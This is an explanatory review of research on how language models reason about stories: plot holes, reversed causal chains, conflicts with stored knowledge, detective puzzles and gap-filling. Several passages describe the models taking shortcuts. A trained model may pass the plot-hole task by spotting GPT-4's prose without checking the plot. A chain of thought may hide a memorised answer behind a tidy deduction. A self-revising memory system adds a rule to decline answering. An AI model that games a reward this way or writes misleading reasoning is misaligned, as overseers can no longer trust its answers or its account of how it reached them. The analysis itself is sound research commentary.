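Training can raise scores on the short tales far above the students' level. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads a model to rewarded answers. The model received a reward of 1 for each correct yes-or-no answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 57% to 89% on the 15% of stories (about 62) that the researchers had held back from training.

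Training also shortened the model's answers from about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 115. When Gurung and colleagues penalised length as well, accuracy rose to 92% with about 17 tokens. Their own method lets the model replace some written steps with internal ones that it never turns into words. With the same penalty, it reached 94% using six tokens, hardly more than the answer itself.

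The small model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's prose and ignore the plot. It would be more surprising if it had learned to find contradictions this well from fewer than 300 training stories, with almost no written reasoning. Every story with a plot hole contains passages rewritten by GPT-4, and the other stories are entirely old prose. One edited Arthurian legend ends with tensions at court "partly fueled by Sir Launcelot's aloof demeanor", a phrase that sounds nothing like the rest of the tale. The training also didn't reward the model for locating the contradiction, because the reward depended only on the yes-or-no answer.

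Ahuja and colleagues had considered a related problem, that models might recognise the originals from their training data. They tried two other sets of clean stories, both also containing machine-written text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with the complete rewrites from step 3 as with the originals. They did much worse with stories in which GPT-4o had added text to resolve the plot hole, though no one checked that these repairs worked. The first result suggests that models not trained on the task weren't relying on differences in style, but a trained model still might. A simple check would be to test the trained Qwen model on the complete rewrites, since if it flagged most of them, it would be detecting GPT-4's prose.

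Training with Gurung and colleagues' method helped another model, Qwen3-4B, less, raising its score from 33% to 60%. Since 33% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, some of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer.

### Newer models and the stories they write

No published study seems to have run either task on the frontier models of 2026. De Langis and colleagues used open models because they needed access to the activations, but anyone could collect the coherence ratings from a commercial model. The newest models that Ahuja and colleagues tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, so the scores don't measure how well current models find plot holes. Ideally, a rerun would use newly edited stories, in case the published ones are in the training data, and would also test people on the longer stories.

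More recent work mostly counts contradictions in stories that models write. Ahuja and colleagues had already tried this with summaries of fairy tales. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon is still supposed to be asleep when he chases the prince. Readers can't fill in the brothers' visit from a script, as they can with the missing decorations in Anne's story.

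*Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces a larger test of this kind, ConStory-Bench, with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model looks for contradictions in the resulting stories, and the score is the number of errors it reports per 10,000 words. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), dividing by length works in this range because the number of reported errors grows roughly in proportion to length, but it doesn't work for much longer stories.

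The accuracy of such a score depends on the model that does the checking. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second pass to confirm each plot hole it reported. It flagged 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the lowest rate among the models tested, but it also flagged 31% of the original fairy tales.

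## Stories told in reverse order or against common knowledge

Language models can misjudge cause and effect even in an internally consistent story if it mentions effects before their causes or its events defy common knowledge. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of story. GPT-4o and other models from 2024 often gave wrong answers about what caused what, and asking for a chain of thought helped little. They did far better when asked to arrange all the events in a causal chain, though the test's design may explain part of the improvement. A reasoning model from 2025 did about as well on reversed stories as on ordinary ones.

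### How a causal graph becomes a story

Yamin and colleagues started with a causal graph and had a language model turn it into a story, so they knew the right answers in advance:

1. They asked the model for 100 to 1,000 distinct events.
2. They picked a few events at random and linked them in a chain, in which each event causes the next.
3. They asked the model for one sentence per link. In a forward story, each sentence mentions the cause first, and the sentences follow the chain from start to end. In a reversed story, each sentence mentions the effect first, and the sentences run from the end of the chain back to the start.

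This produced about 2,500 stories, with chains of 4 to 20 events. The instructions required each sentence to make clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause, which is the necessity test from research on human readers.

The method works only if the finished story matches its chain. For an earlier version of the paper, *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), some of the authors read 100 stories without knowing the chains and recovered the right order 98% of the time. For the 2026 version, three graduate students from outside the team read 450 stories, including some built from web pages. Two students read each story, and both reconstructed the whole chain correctly for 97% to 98% of the stories.

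### The art exhibition, told backwards

One story told in reverse order begins with a charity fundraiser, which was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. In the second sentence, the wine tasting took place because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience. The causal chain therefore runs from the exhibition to the wine tasting to the fundraiser.

If the question is whether the art exhibition caused the fundraiser, the right answer is yes, because the prompt instructs the model to count indirect causes. Neither sentence mentions both events, so the model has to combine information from both sentences. A model that took the first event mentioned as the cause would identify the fundraiser as the cause of the exhibition.

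Yamin and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer:

| Method | What the model reads | What the model writes | Who answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | the story and the question | yes or no | the model |
| Chain of thought | the story and the question | reasoning, then yes or no | the model |
| Worked examples | a few tiny stories with answers, then the story and the question | yes or no | the model |
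| Extracted graph | the story and the names of the events | the events in causal order | a program, which checks whether the exhibition leads to the fundraiser |
| Graph plus story | the story, the model's own graph and the question | yes or no | the model |

GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones, whether the prompt used a direct question, a chain of thought or worked examples. One of the worked examples was a reversed story about rain making plants grow, but it didn't help much.

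The extracted graph was as accurate for reversed stories as for forward ones, and Yamin and colleagues report that it outperformed the other methods on reversed stories by about 50%. GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers about reversed stories also often disagreed with the graph the model had extracted from the same text. The model could evidently work out the order of causes but didn't reliably use it when answering a question.

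GPT-4o can't have relied on order of mention alone. A model that did so would answer every question correctly for forward stories and none correctly for reversed ones. The scale on the chart of GPT-4o's results starts at 40%, so the model seems to have answered a good share of the questions about reversed stories correctly.

### Where a habit of following order could come from

Text tends to mention causes before their effects. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) searched a large collection of text, of the kind used to train language models, for 40 well-known causal pairs such as smoking and cancer. When both words occurred close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. This tendency is modest, but a model can learn to use it to predict text.

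Joshi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 models on made-up statements such as "event40 happened before event28". When the earlier event always came first in the sentence, the 7-billion-parameter model learned little except the position of the event names. It accepted the right causal link in 93% of cases when the test sentence kept that order ("X causes Y"), but in only 2% when the sentence reversed it ("Y is caused by X"). Larger models showed the same pattern.

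Mixing both orders into the training text reduced this problem but exposed another. The models now tended to treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one, even though the text gave only their order in time. People also make this error, known as the post hoc fallacy. Larger models made it more often. It became less common when the researchers added explicit statements about which events did and didn't cause each other.

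The Llama 2 models learned about these events in training, whereas GPT-4o was given the art exhibition story in its prompt. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the GPT-4o case, since it tested seven models on pairs of events joined by explicit connecting words. The order in which a sentence mentioned the events strongly influenced the models' answers, and the models tended to confuse temporal relations with causal ones. Even the best models struggled to reach 80% accuracy.

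Models can also confuse cause and effect when the events are not part of a story. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models judged about half of the cause-and-effect pairs to be causal even after the researchers swapped the cause and the effect. The researchers acknowledge that some of these answers may be right, because climate events can feed back into one another.

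Models may instead struggle with reversed stories because they have trouble using information in a different order from the one in which they received it. *The Curse of Verbalization* (2026) reports that models solve mathematical problems better when the facts appear in the order in which the solution needs them. If the same is true of stories, GPT-4o might understand that the wine tasting led to the fundraiser, since one sentence states it, and fail only when it has to work through several sentences from last to first. Separate scores for neighbouring and distant events would help distinguish the two explanations, but Yamin and colleagues report averages over all pairs.

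### Why giving the story back removed the gain

For reversed stories, GPT-4o's whole gain from using its extracted graph alone disappeared when the prompt also included the story. This happened even though the prompt included an explanation that each event in the list causes every event after it, so the model could have answered just by checking which event comes first.

Yamin and colleagues conjecture that drawing the graph forces the model to reason about the whole story, and that when it sees the story again it goes back to the shortcut of following the order of mention. They didn't test this directly, and a simpler explanation also fits their results. In the graph-only method, a program reads the answer off the extracted graph, and GPT-4o is never asked the question. The drop could therefore come from asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question at all, rather than from showing it the story again.

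A fairer comparison would give the model its graph and the question without the story. If GPT-4o then answered correctly, the story would have caused its mistakes; otherwise, the problem would be in how it answers causal questions. The latter seems less likely for reversed stories, since GPT-4o answered the same kind of question very well about forward ones. However, it could have done so by relying on the order in which events are mentioned, which gives the right answer in forward stories.

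### A stressful job and a sharper mind

To set a story against common knowledge, Yamin and colleagues asked a model for pairs in which an event leads to the opposite of its normal effect. A stressful job makes someone happier, for example, and lack of sleep improves her thinking. They then put the first event of each pair in the first half of the chain and the second event in the second half:

stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function

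In the resulting story, a woman's demanding job costs her sleep. The lack of sleep makes her euphoric and cheerful at work, and her happiness seems to improve her thinking. The story supports answering "yes" to whether the stressful job led to increased happiness, while stored knowledge supports "no". The researchers always told these stories in forward order so that order of mention wouldn't add to the difficulty.

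GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge and poorly on those that contradicted it. Using the extracted graph again removed most of the difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than two smaller Llama 3.1 models on the stories that contradicted common knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the larger models had learned from more text. Stored knowledge hurt performance on these stories, whereas de Langis and colleagues thought it helped models notice that something was wrong in the stories about deserts and vegetarians.

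A reader of a story that contradicts common knowledge has to set aside a few beliefs and keep the rest, because understanding what a job or a lack of sleep is still takes stored knowledge. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025) points out that existing techniques for making models follow the text they are given aren't designed for this selective use of knowledge.

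### Chains built from web pages

People rarely write claims such as "a job improves the mind by preventing sleep", so Yamin and colleagues also used causal claims that people have actually made. They took these from *CauseNet*, a collection that Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) extracted from Wikipedia and about 733 million English web pages. Heindorf and colleagues began with eight familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer. They found sentences containing both terms in a pair, then used the wording of those sentences to find more pairs. The full collection has 11.6 million causal links, an estimated 83% of which were extracted correctly. A smaller version has 197,806 links, with an estimated 96% extracted correctly.

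A link in CauseNet means that some web page claims one thing may cause another, directly or indirectly. The page may claim less than that, because two of the ten wordings that yielded the most links use "associated with".

Yamin and colleagues joined such links into chains of three to nine events and turned the chains into text in two ways. For one version, GPT-4o wrote a sentence or two for each link. For the other, they used the original web sentences, after a language model had checked that each one followed logically from the one before.

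To find pairs of events that conflicted with a model's stored knowledge, the researchers asked the model whether the first event typically affects the second, and whether such an effect would be atypical. A pair counted as a conflict if the model answered "no" and then "yes", as it did for streambank erosion and higher prices. About 5% of the relations conflicted in this way. The researchers collected 100 stories with a conflict and 100 without, all told forwards.

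The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and text | Conflict with stored knowledge? | Direct question | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sentences by GPT-4o | no | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o, sentences by GPT-4o | yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | no | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
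| Llama 3.1 8B, sentences by GPT-4o | no | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentences by GPT-4o | yes | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | no | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | yes | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

For the pairs in conflict, the right answer is always "yes", since the chain contains a link that contradicts the model's stored knowledge. GPT-4o's score of 52.1% therefore means that it denied the link in nearly half the cases, not that it was guessing. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score on conflicts by five or six percentage points, but slightly lowered Llama's score on one kind of text and hardly changed it on the other.

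Yamin and colleagues give margins of error below 0.3 for these scores, which seems too small. A nine-event story has 36 pairs of events, so 100 stories would contain at most 3,600 conflicting pairs. With that many pairs, the margin for a score near 50% would be about 1.6 points, and it would be wider if answers about the same story tend to be right or wrong together. The drop caused by conflict and the gain from the extracted graph are much larger than 1.6 points, but the benefit of a chain of thought is less certain.

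### Can a "no" be the better answer?

The scoring assumes that the cause of a cause is also a cause. By this rule, the storm that blew down Marta's fence caused her to notice her neighbour's green door, though few people would say so. Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out pairs linked only through intermediate events. Yamin and colleagues did tell the models that indirect causes count, so a model that denied such links wasn't following the instructions, at least for stories with a single connected plot.

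Many of the texts made of web sentences don't contain a connected causal chain. One is meant to run from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. The text first describes a serial bully who is angry because of rejection, then a lender that rejects applications because of bad credit, which bankruptcy can cause. These are two different rejections, so nothing connects the bankruptcy to the bully's anger. Yet "yes" is scored as the correct answer to whether bankruptcy leads to anger. Such mismatches are likely because CauseNet records causal links between general concepts without the conditions under which they hold.

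The score of 52.1% therefore probably exaggerates how often GPT-4o misread a text. The sentences GPT-4o wrote are a better test, because the researchers asked it to make each part follow from the last, though some also reach odd conclusions. In one story, higher prices reduce demand, which forces suppliers to lower their prices, so higher prices count as a cause of lower prices. But GPT-4o's score still fell from 99.8% to 67.2% when a pair conflicted with its stored knowledge, and unclear text is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

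### Does drawing a graph make a model reason better?

The extracted graph may succeed partly because its prompt rules out one wrong answer. The published prompt for the CauseNet stories lists the events in random order and tells the model to arrange all of them in a single chain, so the model can put bankruptcy before or after anger but can't answer that the two are unconnected. A direct question allows the answer "no", which is the wrong answer GPT-4o gave about pairs that conflict with common knowledge.

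All the stories in the table are also told in forward order, so a model could get a perfect score with the extracted graph by listing events in the order the text mentions them. The rise from 52.1% to 93.2% might therefore mean that the model switched from one shortcut, using stored knowledge, to another, using order of mention, which works for these stories. Yamin and colleagues suggest instead that the model pays more attention to the whole story when it has to extract a graph.

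The reversed stories are better evidence for the method, because copying the order of mention would produce an entirely backwards chain. The extracted graph did well on these too. The tests lack reversed stories that also defy common knowledge. It would also help to ask a direct question with the same two choices that the graph allows, such as whether the stressful job led to the happiness or the happiness led to the stressful job.

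Using the prompt in practice requires someone to name the events and know that they form a chain. The events in Marta's story don't, so a model that followed the prompt would have to force the green door into one. If it placed the door before the bridge, it would imply that the fresh paint helped her catch the goat.

### Length, forks and colliders

Models answered direct questions about stories told in reverse or against common knowledge less accurately as the causal chains grew longer. When they used the extracted graph, their accuracy often stayed high at every length. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models rely more on shortcuts in longer stories.

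But longer chains also change the questions. In a chain of $n$ events, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, of which $n-1$ are neighbours, so the share of neighbours is

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

In a four-event chain, half of all pairs are neighbours, and a single sentence states the link between them. In a 20-event chain, only a tenth are neighbours, and answering a question about another pair may require combining up to 19 sentences. The decline in accuracy could come from these extra steps rather than from greater reliance on shortcuts. Accuracy fell less on forward stories, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the shortcut gives the right answer on those stories without any of the steps.

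Real stories seldom form a simple chain, so Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories with forks, in which one event causes several others, and colliders, in which several events cause the same one. For example, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets (a fork), which together cause a traffic jam (a collider). Models did somewhat worse on these stories than on chains, but the drop was much smaller than for stories told in reverse or stories that conflicted with the models' stored knowledge. This fits a 2025 finding, cited by Yamin and colleagues, that GPT-4o's judgments about a single collider are similar to people's.

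Extracting a graph did not clearly improve results on the CauseNet stories with forks and colliders, perhaps partly because of the prompt. In the only version they print for CauseNet, Yamin and colleagues ask for a single chain. A chain can't show rain separately causing a flood and an outage, because one of those two effects would have to cause the other.

### What the comparison with people leaves open

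The students' scores of 97% to 98% show that the stories are clear enough for people to put the events in order. The scores aren't a full human baseline, because the students didn't answer the yes-or-no questions that the models failed. They received the names of the events and reconstructed the chain, as the models did for the extracted graph. A student could arrange bankruptcy, bad credit, rejection and anger in the expected order and still deny that the bankruptcy made the bully angry.

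People might find reversed stories harder too. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) cites brain research suggesting that people prefer to hear about events in the order they happened. If students took longer or made more mistakes on direct questions about reversed stories, GPT-4o's difficulty would look less unusual.

The test also requires much less inference than the stories about Anne's cake or George and Marie. Yamin and colleagues deliberately stated every causal link so that readers wouldn't need common sense to supply one. A model's errors therefore show that it didn't combine or accept what the text said. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find a cause the writer left out.

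Models seem to identify causal links less accurately when a text states them less explicitly. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to draw causal graphs from academic writing. Each score combined the share of true links a model found with the share of its reported links that were right. Scores were about half as high for the least explicit texts as for the most explicit ones. All the models struggled even with the most explicit texts, so GPT-4o's near-perfect graphs of simple chains are weak evidence of how well it would do on ordinary prose.

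### Reasoning models

For the 2026 version, Yamin and colleagues added GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, set to a high level of reasoning. It did about equally well on forward and reversed stories, and significantly better than the other models on stories that defied common knowledge. The problems with direct questions are therefore mainly limited to the 2024 models, at least for the short, explicit stories in this test. The researchers report no results from GPT-5 Thinking on the CauseNet stories.

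Unlike many of the older models, GPT-5 Thinking made some mistakes on forward stories. Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign of actual reasoning, since a model that just followed the order of mention would have made none. The mistakes count against that shortcut, but they don't show what the model did instead. It may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as a cause, for example by rejecting links that run through many intermediate events.

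GPT-5's training in long chains of thought is a likely reason for its improvement over GPT-4o, though the models also differ in other ways. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step made little difference, so if reasoning explains the improvement, the kind or amount of reasoning must matter. Testing the same model at several levels of reasoning effort would show how much the amount matters.

No one seems to have published a rerun on models released in 2026, but a related mistake appears in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (October 2026), in which a model revised its own instructions for answering questions about a user's past conversations. One revision added an instruction to organise events chronologically, which made their sequence clearer but sometimes led the model to treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one. The model then added a rule to look for an explicit causal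 link and decline to answer if there was none. That rule suits records of conversations, but a reader who applied it to fiction would miss the many causes that writers leave unstated.

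## Does written reasoning help with detective stories and missing sentences?

Asking for a chain of thought helped GPT-4o little on stories told in reverse order, which state every causal link. A detective story leaves the reader to infer these links, so written reasoning might help a model more there. In one test, a chain of thought raised GPT-4's score on short mysteries from 27% to 38%, while people solved 47% on average. Supplying a missing sentence in a story is a different kind of task because many sentences would fit. Ten open models scored only about 0.6% higher when asked to reason first, but the test was too crude to rule out a larger benefit.

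Both tasks involve abduction, which means inferring an explanation for what one has observed. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) divides abduction into two stages, producing possible explanations and choosing the best one. A mystery with a list of suspects supplies the possible explanations, so the reader only has to choose, but a reader filling a gap in a story has to produce them first.

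### The True Detective puzzles

For *True Detective*, Del and Fishel (2022) collected 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where professional and aspiring authors publish short crime stories. The stories average about 1,200 words and are meant for readers in the sixth to eighth grades. Near the end, a character typically announces that they know who did it, and the reader picks the culprit from a list of suspects, usually four. Random guessing would solve 24% of the puzzles.

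The human baseline comes from the website's records, which count only each person's first try at a puzzle. With nearly 2,000 attempts per puzzle, the average of 47% correct is precise, but it describes only the site's visitors, who may include many schoolchildren. The ten best solvers got 80% to 90% right.

Del and Fishel tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and, in 2023, GPT-4, none of which is a reasoning model. They either asked for an immediate answer, told the model to think step by step first, or gave it the story author's solution and asked only for the final answer. These solutions average 265 words and explain how a character in the story worked out the truth.

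| Reader or model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought | Author's solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (FeedME) | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 (PPO) | 26% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 38% | 83% |
| Average person | 47% | – | – |
| Ten best people | 80–90% | – | – |

GPT-4 solved about 21 more puzzles with a chain of thought than without one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The small changes for the GPT-3.5 models could easily be due to chance. Del and Fishel suggest that these models may have been too weak to write helpful chains.

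The last column mostly tests reading comprehension, since the solution gives the case against one suspect, but it also helps show where the models fail. If GPT-4 could use its own correct explanations as well as the supplied ones, it found the right explanation for at most 46% of the puzzles (38 divided by 83). The real share is probably lower, because faulty reasoning sometimes still leads to the right suspect. GPT-4 therefore failed mainly at finding the explanation. The better GPT-3.5 model also had trouble picking the suspect from an explanation, and missed more than a third of the puzzles even when given the solution.

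Some of the puzzles may be bad, as Del and Fishel acknowledge. They note that even the best human solvers failed on quite a few, as did GPT-4 when it was given the solution. GPT-4 with a chain of thought also tended to fail on the puzzles that people found hard.

### Where a chain can go wrong

Here is an invented mystery. A village hall keeps a silver cup in an outbuilding across an unpaved yard. On the evening of a concert, the caretaker saw the cup at seven, and by nine it was gone. Heavy rain began at half past seven and turned the yard to mud, but the floor of the outbuilding was clean. Three people had keys. Paul was on stage from seven to eight. Ines missed her bus and arrived at eight. Ruth sold tickets from half past seven until nine and never left the desk.

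The answer is Ruth. If the thief had crossed the yard after the rain began, there would have been mud on the floor, so the theft took place between seven and half past. Paul was on stage then, Ines was still on her way, and Ruth's alibi hadn't started.

A chain that leaves out the clean floor allows for the theft to have happened at any time up to nine. Ruth then seems the least likely suspect, because she has an alibi for most of the evening, while Paul and Ines were both free after eight. Another chain might include the floor but explain it wrongly, for example by saying that the thief wiped it, which points to someone with time to spare, such as Paul. A third might be right until the last step, establishing that the theft happened before half past seven, when Ines had not yet arrived, but still end by naming her as the thief because arriving late looks suspicious.

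Giving GPT-4 the author's solution tests only the last step. To find out whether the model misses clues or connects them wrongly, researchers could give it a list of the relevant clues without any reasoning. If its score then rose close to 83%, its main problem would be noticing clues, but if the score stayed near 38%, the problem would be connecting them.

### Newer models and longer chains

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 27 sets of abduction problems. One set was a sample of 50 True Detective puzzles, of which the best model solved 73.3%. That is well above the human average but below the ten best solvers, though with only 50 puzzles the margin of error is about 12 points. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

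Part of the improvement may come from memory. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) points out that the puzzles come from a public website, so models may have seen some of them in training. It also describes a test in which GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. The mysteries have a median length of about 220 pages, yet GPT-4o did more than twice as well on them as GPT-4 did on five-minute puzzles. Replacing the characters' names lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1% to 3%, but this doesn't rule out recall, because a model that knows a famous plot could probably recognise it under other names.

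Salimi and colleagues also tried Jev, a commercial system that picks from a list of options without writing any text. It got 88.0% on e-CARE, a test of short cause-and-effect explanations, and few of the language models' scores were higher. It got 36.0% on True Detective, which fits the idea that long cases require more than a quick judgement of plausibility. However, Jev's maker hasn't disclosed how the system is built, so the low score may have nothing to do with the lack of written reasoning.

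Across the problem sets, accuracy was highest for short chains of reasoning and declined as the chains grew longer. For two of the three models analysed, it fell below the accuracy of direct answers. Hard problems probably call for longer chains, so this pattern alone can't show that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. The plot-hole experiment is better evidence because it varied reasoning effort on the same stories. More effort didn't help o1 or o3-mini on the short stories.

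The chains that ended in wrong answers also covered somewhat fewer of the available observations and compared the candidate explanations less thoroughly. They had more unresolved contradictions from their first steps. In their middle steps, they had more backtracking and expressions of doubt than successful chains, so backtracking was more often a sign of trouble than of a successful correction.

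A detective story often introduces a false suspect early, and the reader must be ready to reject that suspect later. Salimi and colleagues tested a similar task using reports of cyberattacks. The models received the evidence in four to six instalments and named the likely attacker after each one, without writing out any reasoning. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Only seven runs started with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. Similarly, in the suspense story, GPT-4 worked out what was bumping on the car roof only after a four-step prompt.

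### Filling 9,142 gaps

Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three consecutive sentences from 3,823 texts and asked models to write the missing part. Two of their four sources contain five-sentence stories, and the others are news reports and Wikipedia articles. In one story, Jack wants to grow vegetables but lives in an apartment, and after the gap his herb garden is growing. In the original, he plants herbs in a window box. A model had him put pots on a sunny balcony instead, which explains the garden just as well.

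The researchers tested 20 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Six are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the context, how well it joined the text on both sides, consistency with the story, and informativeness.

Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters produced unusable text when told to reason, so Hossain and colleagues compared styles of reasoning only on the ten largest. The models' average rating was 3.80 with a plain instruction, 3.82 with a chain of thought, and 3.81 when they were told to first identify causes and effects. Telling them to consider alternative events lowered the rating to 3.65, perhaps because it drew them away from the story they were supposed to complete.

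With a chain of thought, ratings rose for six of the ten models and fell for four. The combined gains of three non-reasoning models (Mistral-small, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral-nemo) were larger than the net gain across all ten. Ratings for the three reasoning models changed by about 0.02 points or less. These models already write a chain before answering, so an instruction to do so adds little. The experiment can't show how much their reasoning helps, because they never answered without it.

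The effect of the reasoning prompts also varies with the kind of text. In ROCStories, one of the two story collections, when the gap was at the beginning, 69% of answers were rated above 4 with the reasoning prompts and 63% with the ordinary ones. For gaps in the middle, the shares were 73% and 67%, and for gaps at the end there was hardly any difference. For news and Wikipedia, the reasoning prompts did worse by three to five points. These figures are rough because they pool several prompts of each type, including some bad ones, but they suggest that reasoning helps more when the missing text describes an event in a plot than when it gives a fact about a town.

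### Did the models have room to reason?

Hossain and colleagues limited each output to twice the length of the missing text. They don't say whether the reasoning counted towards this limit. If it did, a model replacing a ten-word sentence would have had about 20 words for its reasoning and answer together, which is hardly enough to begin a chain of reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on whether the length limit cut the models' reasoning short. One published answer, about a tennis player whose racket string breaks, stops mid-sentence at "he decided to learn how to". It has 23 words, the same number as the original text, so it should have fitted easily within a limit of twice the original. Something else may have used up the rest, such as an introduction or reasoning that the researchers later removed. But the large reasoning models, which tend to write long chains, earned ratings similar to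 the others', and under a strict limit they would seldom have reached an answer at all. Until someone repeats the experiment with a generous limit, the 0.6% is best treated as the effect of the instruction to reason, which may be smaller than the effect of a complete chain.

The automated judge is a more certain problem. It gave the broken-off tennis answer 5 out of 5 for fluency. In another story, Erin loves football, and the sentence after the gap is "He stopped playing football with them." A model filled the gap by writing that Erin had suffered a serious injury, which leaves nobody for "them" to refer to. In the original, Erin's friends tackled too roughly. The model's answer still got full marks in every category, as did a sentence containing two invented percentages about households in an Arkansas town.

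Two people rated 300 of the answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.6 and 0.56. That is reasonable agreement for a task like this, but the effect being measured is tiny. When a different model judged a sample of the answers, the rating of one system with a chain of thought rose by 0.24, more than ten times the average gain. The ratings also put Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, ahead of all the larger ones, which may reflect the judge's preferences as much as the quality of the models. There is also no human baseline, though the judge could have provided a rough one by rating the original sentences.

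### Other tasks with many possible answers

In the broader comparison in *AbductionBench*, a chain of thought helped most when a model had to combine stated facts. It raised the score of one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, from 13.3% to 68.0% on a logic test and from 23.3% to 42.7% on medical diagnosis. But it improved none of the eight models on UNcommonsense, which asks for an explanation of an unusual situation. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7% with or without one, and the other seven lost between 1 and 16 points.

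Scoring may explain some of these losses. For UNcommonsense, a judge model compared each answer with a reference explanation and marked it right or wrong, so a sensible but different explanation could fail. A model that reasons for longer might move away from the obvious explanation and lose marks. The same problem probably affects ART, in which models explain how one event in a very short story led to another. The average score was 84.5% for choosing an explanation and 38.2% for writing one. Writing is surely harder, but a strict judge would widen the gap. Hossain and colleagues' judge, however, seems to accept too many answers.

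More reasoning also changed little in *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), which varied the amount of reasoning models did on 21 stories with human annotations. The models listed what each character in a story knows or believes. If Alice moves a ball while Bob is out of the room, for example, Bob still believes it is in its old place. The models then labelled beliefs by properties such as whether they are true and who shares them.

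| Model and setting | Beliefs found (F1) | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 65.3 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 64.6 | 92.9% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | not tested | 92.0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | not tested | 92.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of annotated beliefs that a model found with the share of the beliefs it listed that matched the annotations. With only 21 stories, all the differences are too small to matter. Extra reasoning may have made little difference because the prompts already divided the task into steps and included worked examples. Extracting a causal graph, which helped GPT-4o so much with reversed stories, also gave the model a fixed structure to fill in. GPT-5 reasoned in both of its settings, so its results compare less reasoning with more.

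### Does the chain report what produced the answer?

A chain of thought may not mention what led to the answer. Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that Ruth took the silver cup. It could still write a neat deduction from the mud and the missed bus, and nothing in the text would show that the answer was memorized.

Salimi and colleagues treat written reasoning as a model's output, not as a record of its internal computation. They also point out that a correct answer may be disconnected from the reasoning before it. Even as plain text, a chain of reasoning is hard to judge by its form. When a model rated the chains on how well they moved from evidence to explanation, the scores were almost the same for right answers (0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) and wrong ones (0.69). It rated far more of the steps as helpful when the answer was right (0.72 against 0.19), but it had been given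 the correct answer, so this difference partly repeats the accuracy scores. The researchers checked only samples of its ratings.

Bawatneh and colleagues also found that some models answered every question about a story correctly, yet wrote lists of beliefs in which a character knew about an event that happened in his absence. The models wrote these lists in response to a separate request, so the errors don't prove that a chain of reasoning leading to an answer would be misleading.

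To find out what produced a model's answer, researchers have to change something and ask again. They could edit the model's chain so that the floor of the outbuilding is muddy, then let it finish. If it accused Ruth as often as before, that step probably wasn't what led it to her. They could also add a note to the prompt claiming that most readers suspect Ines. If the model then accused Ines more often but its chains never mentioned the note, the chains would be leaving out a cause of the answer. This applies the necessity test to the model instead of the story, by checking whether the model would have accused Ines without the note.

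## Finding the direct cause of a news event

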